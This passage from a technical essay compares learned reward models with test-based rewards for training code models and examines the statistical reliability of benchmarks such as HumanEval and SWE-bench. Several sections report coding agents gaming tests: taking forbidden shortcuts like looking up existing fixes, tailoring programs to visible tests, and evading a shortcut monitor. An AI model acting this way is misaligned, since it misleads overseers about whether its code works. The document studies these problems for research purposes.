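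Tests on finished code can also underestimate how useful a reward model is for training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a policy can turn out well even if its reward model is imperfect, and recommends evaluating both. A reward model that misjudges many pairs might still train a policy to write working code if its mistakes are scattered and the policy never learns to exploit them. To find out, researchers have to train a policy and run its programs, as the developers of the coding reward models AceCoder and SWE-RM did.

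## Training on learned reward compared with training on test results

Two reward models that are equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts can have opposite effects in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for reward models used with coding agents. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole software project until it has a fix for a reported issue. The reward model then scores the run based on its record and the final code change.

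Shum and colleagues first used two reward models, which they call verifier A and verifier B, to pick the best of many attempts at the same task. Verifier A raised the share of resolved issues by 4.7 percentage points, and verifier B raised it by 4.5. They then trained a policy against each. The policy improved steadily with verifier A, but training with verifier B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

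### What selection leaves out

Picking the best run depends only on which run scores highest, while training uses all the scores. The two reward models differed greatly across the full set of scores. Verifier A's AUC, the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, was 0.095 higher than verifier B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds twice:

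| Run | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|
| First success | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second success | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| First failure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second failure | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both reward models give the first success the highest score, so they are equally useful for selection. But A scores both successes above both failures, while B misorders two of the four success-failure pairs.

The effect on training depends on the algorithm. Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

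advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the example, B's average reward is 0.575. The second success is below that average and the first failure is above it, so training against B makes that success less likely and that failure slightly more likely.

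### Ranking errors and calibration errors

Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to verifier B's weaker ranking and poorer calibration, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The verifiers also learned from different data, though each had 20,000 agent runs. Verifier A's runs came from several agents and several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure. Verifier B's came from Claude Sonnet 4 on a single collection, with four failures for every success. Verifier B may have been less accurate on runs by other models.

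Calibration is easy to measure here because these reward models are trained to output "yes" or "no" for whether a run resolved the issue, rather than trained on comparisons. The score is the probability of "yes".

A perfectly calibrated reward doesn't always give the same average update as true correctness, although an appendix to the paper argues that it does. A reward model that gives every run the same score can be perfectly calibrated and still give the policy nothing to learn from. Calibration errors can also make updates less noisy, contrary to the appendix's claim that they always add noise. If every score were half the true success rate, the updates in the appendix's simple model would be half as large and would vary less.

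Some calibration errors have no effect under GRPO. Halving every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because it halves both the standard deviation and each score's distance from the average. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves them unchanged. An error matters when it differs between responses to the same prompt, for example when polished code that fails gets too much reward and untidy code that works gets too little.

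Another of the paper's experiments shows that calibration can vary widely with little effect on selection. Shum and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of successes and failures and used each to choose among 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The calibration error ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, but the share of issues resolved stayed between 69.4% and 71.8%. The best result came from a reward model with a calibration error of 0.299.

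Much of this calibration error probably comes from scores that are uniformly too low. The worst-calibrated model trained on eight failures for every success, so it would have learned to predict success about 11% of the time, but Qwen3-Coder-Max resolves 67% of issues with a single run. That gap of 56 percentage points is close to the measured error of 0.541. Such an error would largely cancel in GRPO. A developer who wants to predict how training will go should therefore check whether the scores correctly separate successful runs from failed ones at the same task. Neither overall calibration nor AUC pooled over many tasks measures this directly.

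### Combining test results with a learned score

After these early trials, Shum and colleagues trained a larger reward model, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 runs. They then compared policies trained with four rewards: SWE-RM's score alone, an execution-based reward (computed by running the tests), a combination of the two, and the score of a poorly calibrated reward model.

In the combined reward, s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1. A run gets:

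- 1 + s if it passes the tests
- s if it finishes but fails the tests
- s − 0.5 if it doesn't finish

A run that passes the tests can therefore never get less reward than one that fails them, whatever scores SWE-RM gives them. The learned score mostly ranks runs with the same test result.

A learned reward is useful because it still distinguishes between attempts when their test results are all the same, which happens often. The policy attempted each training task 16 times. If it solves a task 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 44% of groups. An execution-based reward then gives every attempt in the group the same value, and the policy learns nothing from them.

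On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects, the policy trained with the combined reward resolved 54.8% and the one trained on tests alone resolved 51.8%. Both figures are pass@1 with greedy decoding. The difference is 15 issues, which could partly be luck, but the combined reward also did best on all four of the other benchmarks. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

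| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training on SWE-RM alone worked about as well as training on test results alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but levelled off below the one trained on the combined reward. Shum and colleagues think this was because nothing corrected SWE-RM's mistakes.

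The policy in the last row did far worse, although its reward model was comparable to SWE-RM at selection. On Terminal Bench, it scored half as much as the policy trained on tests alone. The name "poorly calibrated" is a little misleading, because the reward model also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 runs. Any of these differences could have hurt the policy.

A reward that includes the test result can still hide a difference in pass@1 if developers log only its average. If every run finishes, the mean combined reward is the pass rate plus the mean learned score. A policy that resolves 50% of its training tasks with a mean learned score of 0.60 gets 1.10, and so does a policy that resolves 55% with a mean learned score of 0.55. Developers can see the difference if they log the pass rate and the learned score separately.

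### Learning a reward from synthetic tests

SWE-RM was trained on test results, so comparing it with an execution-based reward partly compares the tests with a learned approximation of them. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison on ordinary programming problems.

Few programming problems come with good tests, so Zeng and colleagues had language models write them. They started with 124,000 Python problems from three public collections. GPT-4o mini rewrote each problem as a well-specified question and generated about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so the team had a stronger code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solve each question and deleted every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. This produced about 87,000 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

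The filter makes the tests for a question consistent with one another, since at least one program passes them all, but it can't guarantee that they are right. If the stronger model misreads a question, the filter deletes correct tests and keeps any that share the mistake. Filtering still helped. A reward model trained on the filtered tests raised the average benchmark score of programs it selected for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.2% to 47.7%.

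To train the reward model, the team sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and formed about 300,000 pairs. The preferred program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the other program's pass rate by more than 40 percentage points. A preferred program could still fail some tests, so the reward model learned to recognize programs that were mostly right.

The reward model was good at selecting programs. When it chose among 64 programs per problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over nine benchmark scores rose from 40.9% with greedy decoding to 49.3%, and its HumanEval score rose from 68.9% to 81.7%. The stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct gained less, from 55.2% to 57.8% on average, and its HumanEval score fell slightly, from 91.5% to 90.9%. But Qwen's sampled programs averaged only 51.0%, well below its greedy ones, so selection raised the score by almost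 7 points over the sampled average.

Zeng and colleagues then trained policies against either this reward model or the tests. The test reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. They used three starting models and got these pass@1 scores, in percent:

| Starting model and reward | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench (completion) | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
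| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 81.7 | 79.4 | 45.6 | 29.0 | 49.6 |
| Reward model | 83.5 | 83.1 | 46.8 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Tests | 84.1 | 80.2 | 46.8 | 30.1 | 50.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base** | 61.6 | 76.9 | 45.8 | 28.7 | 44.4 |
| Reward model | 83.5 | 80.2 | 41.9 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Tests | 84.1 | 82.3 | 48.6 | 28.5 | 52.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct** | 91.5 | 82.8 | 49.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Reward model | 89.0 | 86.0 | 50.4 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
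| Tests | 90.9 | 84.1 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 55.9 |

On average, training on learned reward worked better from the first starting model, and training on test results worked better from the other two. On HumanEval, training on test results did better from all three models, though by as little as one problem. On MBPP, training on learned reward did better from both instruction-tuned models. A study that used only one of these benchmarks could therefore have favored either method, depending on which benchmark it used.

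The difference is clearest for the base model, which had no instruction tuning. Training against the reward model raised its HumanEval score by 22 points but lowered its scores on the harder BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Alternatively, the reward model may have been less accurate on the base model's programs because its training pairs came from the instruction-tuned version.

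For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same reward model improved the average score by 2.6 points when used for selection but by only 0.1 when used for training. The policy and the programs in the preference pairs came from the same model, so programs unfamiliar to the reward model are a less likely explanation for the small training gain, at least at the start of training. But training on test results added only 0.7 points, so this policy may have had little left to learn from the training problems with either reward.

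### Why a learned reward might beat the tests it learned from

A reward model trained on test results can be a better training signal than the results themselves. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) compares a policy trained directly on the pass and fail results for the training programs with one trained against a reward model that was itself trained on those results. The policy trained against the reward model did clearly better on two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, and DeepSeek's developers used the reward model in all their later experiments.

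Their explanation is that some problems have too few tests, so a wrong program can pass. A reward model is trained on results from many problems and may learn to recognize mistakes that the tests for one problem miss. Suppose that a common kind of program crashes on an empty list, but only 70% of problems test for one. An execution-based reward accepts the faulty program on the other 30%. The reward model would learn from all the problems that such programs usually fail, and could give them a low score even where no test exposes the mistake.

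A reward model can correct bad test results only if the gaps in the tests vary from problem to problem. If almost no problem had a test with an empty list, the reward model would learn to score programs that fail on an empty list as correct. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* compares only the final policies, on benchmarks that aren't public, so it doesn't show whether the reward model corrected bad test results.

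DeepSeek made the opposite choice for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, training it on rule-based rewards for maths and code, such as whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes more compute and complicates the process. The two decisions are compatible if the better choice depends on the length of training. A reward model can be a better guide than incomplete tests early on, but a longer run gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

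A maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides cleaner evidence for learned reward. A maths problem with a single answer doesn't have the problem of missing tests, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. They trained Qwen1.5-7B on elementary school problems from the Chinese dataset Ape210K. For the reward, they used a reward model trained on preferences, an answer checker, or a combination of the two. They evaluated the policies on 5,000 other problems from Ape210K and on CMATH, a separate set of 1,700 problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

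| Training reward | Ape210K, PPO-S | Ape210K, PF-PPO | CMATH, PPO-S | CMATH, PF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 84.1 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 95.1 |
| Answer checker | 82.1 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Combination | 83.9 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 94.2 |

With ordinary PPO, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 2.0 points higher on Ape210K than the policy trained on the answer checker, a difference of about 100 problems. The choice of test problems alone would not usually produce a gap this large, though a second training run might give a different one. The policy trained on the answer checker scored lower even though the evaluation also checks final answers.

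One possible reason is that an answer checker gives every correct solution the same reward, so a policy that already solves about 80% of problems gets the maximum reward for most of its responses. A reward model might still score clear reasoning higher than a lucky guess, and clear reasoning could help on other problems.

The experiment also gives evidence about why PF-PPO works. Zhang and colleagues designed PF-PPO to avoid unreliable rewards, but an answer checker only distinguishes right from wrong, so it has no unreliable middle range. PF-PPO still gained 1.7 points with the answer checker on Ape210K, almost as much as the 2.1 it gained with the reward model. This fits the possibility that filtering helps by providing clearer contrasts. On CMATH, however, PF-PPO gained only 0.4 points with the answer checker and 2.8 with the reward model, which fits the reliability explanation better.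 These gains are measured against PPO-S, so some of them may come from generating several responses per prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also tried PF-PPO on a mixture of tasks with a Doubao model. PF-PPO scored 1.0 to 2.3 points higher than PPO-S on logic, maths and several other kinds of task. On 3,933 code problems, it scored 55.8%, 0.2 points lower than PPO-S. PF-PPO's advantage on HumanEval therefore doesn't extend to every model and set of code problems.

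### Partial credit for tests passed

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the usual all-or-nothing reward with a pass-rate reward, which gives a program credit for each test it passes. Under the pass-rate reward, a program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9 instead of 0, which seems to make an execution-based reward more informative.

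They trained three models on about 3,500 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench and tested them on 403 others. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and everything except the reward stayed the same. For one model they also repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the average scores on the two benchmarks, in percent:

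| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made almost no difference to pass@1 in three of the four comparisons and lowered it by 2.2 points in the other. In all four, it lowered pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts works. In the first comparison, it sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared as training went on. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, nor did switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through training.

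The pass-rate reward gave the policy more varied feedback. Among groups where the rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether this feedback made correct programs more likely.

They took 392 problems for which none of the policy's 16 programs was fully correct and found a correct reference solution to each. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update using the pass-rate rewards and measured the change in the logarithm of the probability of writing the reference solution:

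Δ = log π_after(reference | problem) − log π_before(reference | problem).

A positive Δ means the update moved the policy towards the reference. The typical change was close to zero. Adding a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group made the update increase the reference's probability noticeably more. On a sample of problems, separate updates with each of the 16 programs showed that some programs increased the reference's probability and others reduced it, so the effects largely cancelled when combined.

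The cause is that a higher pass rate doesn't always mean a program is closer to being correct. In one of the problems, a program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program multiplies all the numbers together and divides by the number at each position. It passes 84% of the tests but becomes too slow when the product gets huge. Another program uses a better method but has a logical error and passes fewer tests. Suppose a group's four programs pass 84%, 40%, 40% and 36% of the tests. The average is 50%, so training encourages only the brute-force program, even if one of the others needs just a small fix.

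Li and colleagues measured how common this is by having DeepSeek-R1 compare each wrong program with the reference. It classified programs as helpful if a small repair would fix them and harmful if they used the wrong algorithm, were too slow or were merely tailored to the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36.5% of these, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 57.4% of all groups, training would have encouraged at least one harmful program while discouraging at least one helpful one.

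The first figure is fairly stable: it stayed between 29% and 37% with reworded instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The second fell as low as 21.5%, so conflicts within a group seem to be common, but how common depends on the judge.

The probe can also miss improvements, because it measures movement towards a single reference solution and most problems have many correct ones. An update could make a different correct program more likely without changing the probability of the reference. The final pass@1 scores don't have this limitation, and they show no reliable gain from partial credit either. The experiments used only Python contest problems and algorithms without a value network, the part of PPO that predicts reward, so the result may not apply to PPO or to coding agents.

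### What a training signal needs besides agreement with the tests

On the training problems, an all-or-nothing test reward agrees perfectly with pass@1, because its average is the pass rate. Yet in *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that beat the test reward on problems with carefully verified tests. Since the reward model was probably not just compensating for bad tests, the result suggests that agreement with pass@1 is not all that matters in a training reward.

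Their preference pairs came from programs that a policy wrote while training on test results, so the pairs covered both its early mistakes and its later, subtler ones. A preferred program had to pass every test, because AceCoder's looser rule worked less well in their experiments. They also added pairs in which the rejected program was a solution to a different problem.

During reinforcement learning, the software gave a reward of ln(1 + e^r) to a response with a single block of syntactically valid code, where r was the reward model's raw score. It gave any other response 0. The function is always positive and rises with r, so valid code always gets more reward than broken code. The reward model's raw scores have no natural zero, so without this rule a program that can't run might get a higher reward than one that can.

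Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 24,000 contest problems with different rewards. The table shows the average percentage of sampled programs that passed the tests on four benchmarks, which is pass@1 under sampling:

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCoder's reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
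| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

Training on either of the two older reward models worked less well than training on test results, while training on CodeScaler worked better. Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage to its graded rewards, which can differ between programs with the same test results. If graded rewards helped mainly by giving the policy something to learn from when every attempt fails, the gains should be largest on hard problems. That is true for the 8B model, which gained about 3 points on Codeforces contest problems and nothing on the easier MBPP. But the 14B model gained most on MBPP, so either graded rewards also help in other ways or chance played a part.

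CodeScaler also beat execution-based reward on two larger collections with synthetic tests, by an average of 0.6 to 2.2 points. It had an advantage in those comparisons because it had already learned from the contest problems' verified tests, which were not available to the policy trained on synthetic tests. CodeScaler can train a policy on new problems that have no tests, but it first needed thousands of well-tested problems to learn from.

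CodeScaler and Skywork's reward model were about equally accurate on the correctness pairs in *Themis*, yet the 8B policy trained against CodeScaler scored 9 points higher. CodeScaler was much more accurate on the pairs altered to fool a judge. When Zhu and colleagues enlarged the training set to 44,000 problems, training against Skywork's reward model collapsed, while the policy trained against CodeScaler reached 39.6%. Resistance to misleading programs may therefore predict success in training better than accuracy on ordinary correctness pairs does, although two reward models are too few to establish this.

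A good training signal has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt, which an all-or-nothing reward can't do when they all fail. It also has to favor programs that are closer to fully correct, which partial credit doesn't reliably do, and remain accurate on the programs the policy learns to write. Mean reward measures none of these properties. Developers can check the last two by regularly sampling new programs from the policy during training, running them against tests the reward doesn't use, and calculating how often the reward ranks a correct program above an incorrect one for the same problem. If that share falls while mean reward rises, the policy is probably learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

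## How far pass@1 on HumanEval can be trusted

Pass@1 can misrank two policies, even though it comes from running the code and is the natural measure to trust when reward disagrees with it. PF-PPO's lead over PPO-M on HumanEval is only 2.7 points, or between four and five of the 164 problems. A gap that small could be due to chance, and HumanEval's tests also accept some incorrect programs.

### Is a lead of 2.7 points more than luck?

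The standard error of a benchmark score measures how much the score would typically change if researchers replaced the problems with others of the same kind. For a pass rate p on n problems, it is √(p(1 − p)/n) (Miller, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024). For a pass@1 of 81% on HumanEval's 164 problems, it is 3.1 points, more than PF-PPO's lead.

Greedy decoding produces the same program every time, so PF-PPO's policy would solve more of these 164 problems than PPO-M's on every run. The uncertainty is whether it would also do better on other problems. Code models are meant to solve more than these 164, and another equally good set might have favoured PPO-M. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise, as distinct from prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's answers to the same question.

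Greedy decoding removes prediction noise but can add data noise. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. With 164 such questions and many sampled answers to each, the standard error would be 2.3 points. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into 100% and every chance below it into 0%, which raises the standard error to 3.9 points.

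Both policies attempted the same problems, so a paired test is more sensitive than one that treats their scores as unrelated. An unpaired test would need a gap of about 8.4 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. The exact paired test ignores every problem that both policies solve or both fail. If the policies were equally good, each remaining problem would be like a coin toss. Suppose PF-PPO alone solves b problems and PPO-M alone solves c, with b larger than c. The p-value is then

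p = 2 · [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c).

The bracket counts the ways that PF-PPO could win at least b of the b + c tosses, and the 2 in front allows for equally lopsided results in PPO-M's favour. These are some of the ways to get a net lead of five problems:

| Solved only by PF-PPO | Solved only by PPO-M | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
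| 15 | 10 | 0.42 |

The first row is the most favourable case, so a net lead of five problems in one run of each method can't reach p < 0.05. A net lead of four gives a p-value of at least 0.125. A net lead of six reaches p = 0.031 only if PPO-M solves no problem that PF-PPO misses.

The last row may be the most realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. At 81% on HumanEval, that means two policies disagree on about 25 problems. PPO-M and PF-PPO started from the same SFT model, so they may disagree on fewer. But even with a paired standard error of 2.1 points, taken from Miller's hypothetical HumanEval comparison, the 95% confidence interval for PF-PPO's lead would run from −1.4 to 6.8 points.

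HumanEval is too small to reliably detect a difference of this size, so none of this is evidence that the two methods are equally good. By Wang's rule of thumb, a benchmark would need about 1,650 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2.7 points from one greedy answer per problem.

### Choosing the best epoch and training only once

The published scores are also harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues kept each method's best result from five epochs. If five checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score will be on average about 1.2 standard deviations too high. This inflates the scores of all methods, especially those whose scores fluctuate more. If the standard deviation between epochs were 1 point for PPO-M and 2 points for PF-PPO, keeping the best result would give PF-PPO a lead of about 1.2 points even if the two methods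 were equally good. The real effect is probably smaller because checkpoints from one run resemble each other.

Zhang and colleagues also plot pass@1 over the course of training, and PF-PPO's curve rises above PPO-M's. Every point on both curves comes from the same 164 problems, so the chart doesn't show data noise, even if the curves stay apart. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified example, one training run was ahead of another at every step, but with one answer per problem its lead was only 1.7 standard errors. The lead grew to 3.5 standard errors after Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging the five epochs of PPO-M and PF-PPO in this way would be more informative than keeping only the best one.

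Most of the paper's HumanEval scores don't correspond to a whole number of problems, so they may be averages. If each score is an average over several training runs, the lead is more trustworthy than the paired test suggests. If each is an average over repeated evaluations of one policy, we can infer little from it about whether a second training run would give the same result.

A paired test on two policies can show that one policy is better than the other, but not that its training method is better, because results also vary between training runs. The spread between seeds can be large, as it was in the arithmetic experiment by Feng and colleagues. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. The differences were statistically significant more often than expected by chance on one benchmark and less often on another. Even if one PF-PPO policy beat one PPO-M policy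 with a p-value of 0.01, PF-PPO might not win again with new seeds.

### What the other results add

Best-random filtering beat PPO-M on all three code benchmarks, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Its leads total about 13 of 702 problems. By Wang's rule, the standard error of that total is about 11 problems, so the p-value would be roughly 0.25. If the methods were equally good and the results independent, best-random filtering would win all three comparisons one time in eight. But the HumanEval and MBPP policies learned from the same data and may come from the same training runs, which would leave only two independent comparisons.

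The gap between Best-random and PPO-S is much harder to explain by chance. Best-random solved about 28 more problems across the three benchmarks, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.01). This supports the claim that PF-PPO improves on ordinary PPO. However, PPO-S also had lower reward, so this comparison can't show whether similar reward hides different correctness. Evidence for that depends on the smaller gap between Best-random and PPO-M.

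Best-random's lead over PPO-M is probably also an overestimate, because best-random had the highest HumanEval score of the eleven strategies. The seven filters that beat PPO-M average 81.9%, which is 1.7 points (about three problems) above PPO-M's score in the main comparison and 1.1 points (about two problems) above its score in the comparison of filters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends that studies of several models pair their results by question and correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

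Zhang and colleagues call any change above 0.5 points in their multi-task test "significant". But even on the largest task, which has 4,466 problems, one model's score has a standard error of 0.7 points.

### Programs that pass HumanEval's tests but don't work

More careful statistics can't correct for tests that wrong programs can pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a HumanEval problem where the program must return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. On HumanEval's tests, the output happened to be in the right order, so the program passed. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

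To find such mistakes, the team built EvalPlus, which generates more tests. For each problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs based on a reference solution. EvalPlus then changed those inputs slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to 1,000 more. It ran each program being tested and the reference solution on every input and compared their outputs. For about half of the problems, the team also wrote rules for which inputs are valid, so that programs wouldn't fail because of invalid ones.

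The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems but an average of 764 tests for each, compared with 9.6 by the team's count of the original tests. These are some of the greedy pass@1 scores, in percent:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34B) | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34B) | 71.3 | 67.1 |

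GPT-4 lost 20 of the 145 problems it had seemed to solve. ChatGPT lost 16 and Phind-CodeLlama only seven, so Phind-CodeLlama went from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead. That nine-problem change is about twice PF-PPO's lead over PPO-M. A difference of four or five false passes between the two policies would erase that lead if PF-PPO's had more, or double it if PPO-M's did.

Best-random also beat PPO-M on LeetCode Contest, which has 100 tests per problem. This is some evidence that weak tests don't explain its lead on HumanEval. But what the tests cover matters more than how many there are. Liu and colleagues reduced HumanEval+ to about 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping those that had caught other models' mistakes, and GPT-4's score rose by less than 2 points.

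The team also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution that checks whether a date is valid rejects 31 December 1999 because it is missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests catches the mistake. A program may therefore fail a benchmark because of an error in the benchmark itself.

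### Contamination and the shrinking number of unsolved problems

Chen and colleagues wrote new problems for HumanEval, but these have been public since 2021, so later models may well have trained on them or on close copies. If so, a high score could partly reflect memorization.

Contamination matters less when comparing PPO-M with PF-PPO than when comparing models from different developers. Both started from the same SFT model, so any solutions it had memorized were available to both policies and would raise both scores. Contamination would also make the comparison less sensitive, because problems that both policies solve from memory can't be used to tell which method is better, which would leave fewer than 164 useful problems. The LeetCode problems may be less contaminated because they are newer, but the oldest date from July 2022, and the base model could have seen those too.

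HumanEval also leaves strong models little room to improve. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the starting point for one of the AceCoder experiments, already solved all but 14 of the problems (91.5%). For a statistically significant improvement on a paired test, a new model would have to solve at least six of those 14, even if it also solved every problem that Qwen solves. Some of the remaining problems may also be flawed. AceCoder's base model scored 61.6%, so the benchmark can still distinguish between weaker models.

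Researchers still use HumanEval. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to pretrain language models, includes both HumanEval and EvalPlus among its benchmarks. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tests how the wording of a prompt affects code, uses greedy pass@1 on HumanEval+. The added tests in HumanEval+ remove many false passes, but it still has only 164 problems, so its standard errors are about as large as HumanEval's.

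### Tests as a proxy for working software

A test suite can pass a program that doesn't do what the user wanted, or fail one that does. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studied both problems in training tasks for coding agents. The tasks came from changes to real GitHub projects and used the tests the developers had added. An automated check confirmed that the tests failed before the original change and passed after it. This shows that the tests run and can tell the two versions apart, but not that they match the written instructions. Some tests checked behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and one kind required a spelling mistake from the original code.

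The team used a language model to find and remove such tasks. Tasks that an earlier model had never solved were much more likely to be flawed than tasks it usually solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. An unsolved problem may be flawed rather than hard, which is a reason to be careful with the last few unsolved problems on any benchmark.

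SWE-bench Verified, an established benchmark, has the same weakness. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

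False passes become more serious when a model learns to seek them out. The Qwen Team trained one agent only on whether its code passed the tests. It trained another with a monitor that penalized forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the existing fix. These are the percentages of tasks solved, first counting every pass and then only passes without a detected shortcut:

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
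|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 65.7 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 50.3 |

On all three benchmarks, the ordinary pass rate is higher for the agent that took more shortcuts. The monitor is an imperfect measure, because an agent might take a shortcut on a task it could have solved without one. The second agent was also trained to avoid detection by this monitor, so the monitor may have missed some of its shortcuts. But the 28-point gap in clean passes on SWE-bench Verified is too large to dismiss, and anyone choosing by pass@1 alone would have picked the wrong agent.

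Hidden tests help, but they miss some incorrect programs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems with some of the tests visible and others hidden. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every visible and hidden test on about 64 of the 145 problems with sound tests, but three of those programs relied on rough rules that worked for the tested cases and not in general. On the other nine problems, the tests either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Agents were much more likely to tailor their programs to the tests on these nine problems, so flawed tests may encourage this behaviour as well as hide it.

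HumanEval gives a policy fewer opportunities of this kind. The policy writes one function and can't see the benchmark's tests or look anything up. PF-PPO also trains on a learned reward, not on test results, so its training doesn't directly encourage programs that exploit tests. Its false passes are more likely to be ordinary mistakes, like ChatGPT's unordered set. Training pushes the policy to raise its reward, while HumanEval affects only the choice of checkpoint, which is a good reason to prefer pass@1 to reward when comparing PPO-M with PF-PPO.

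### What a passing program can still lack

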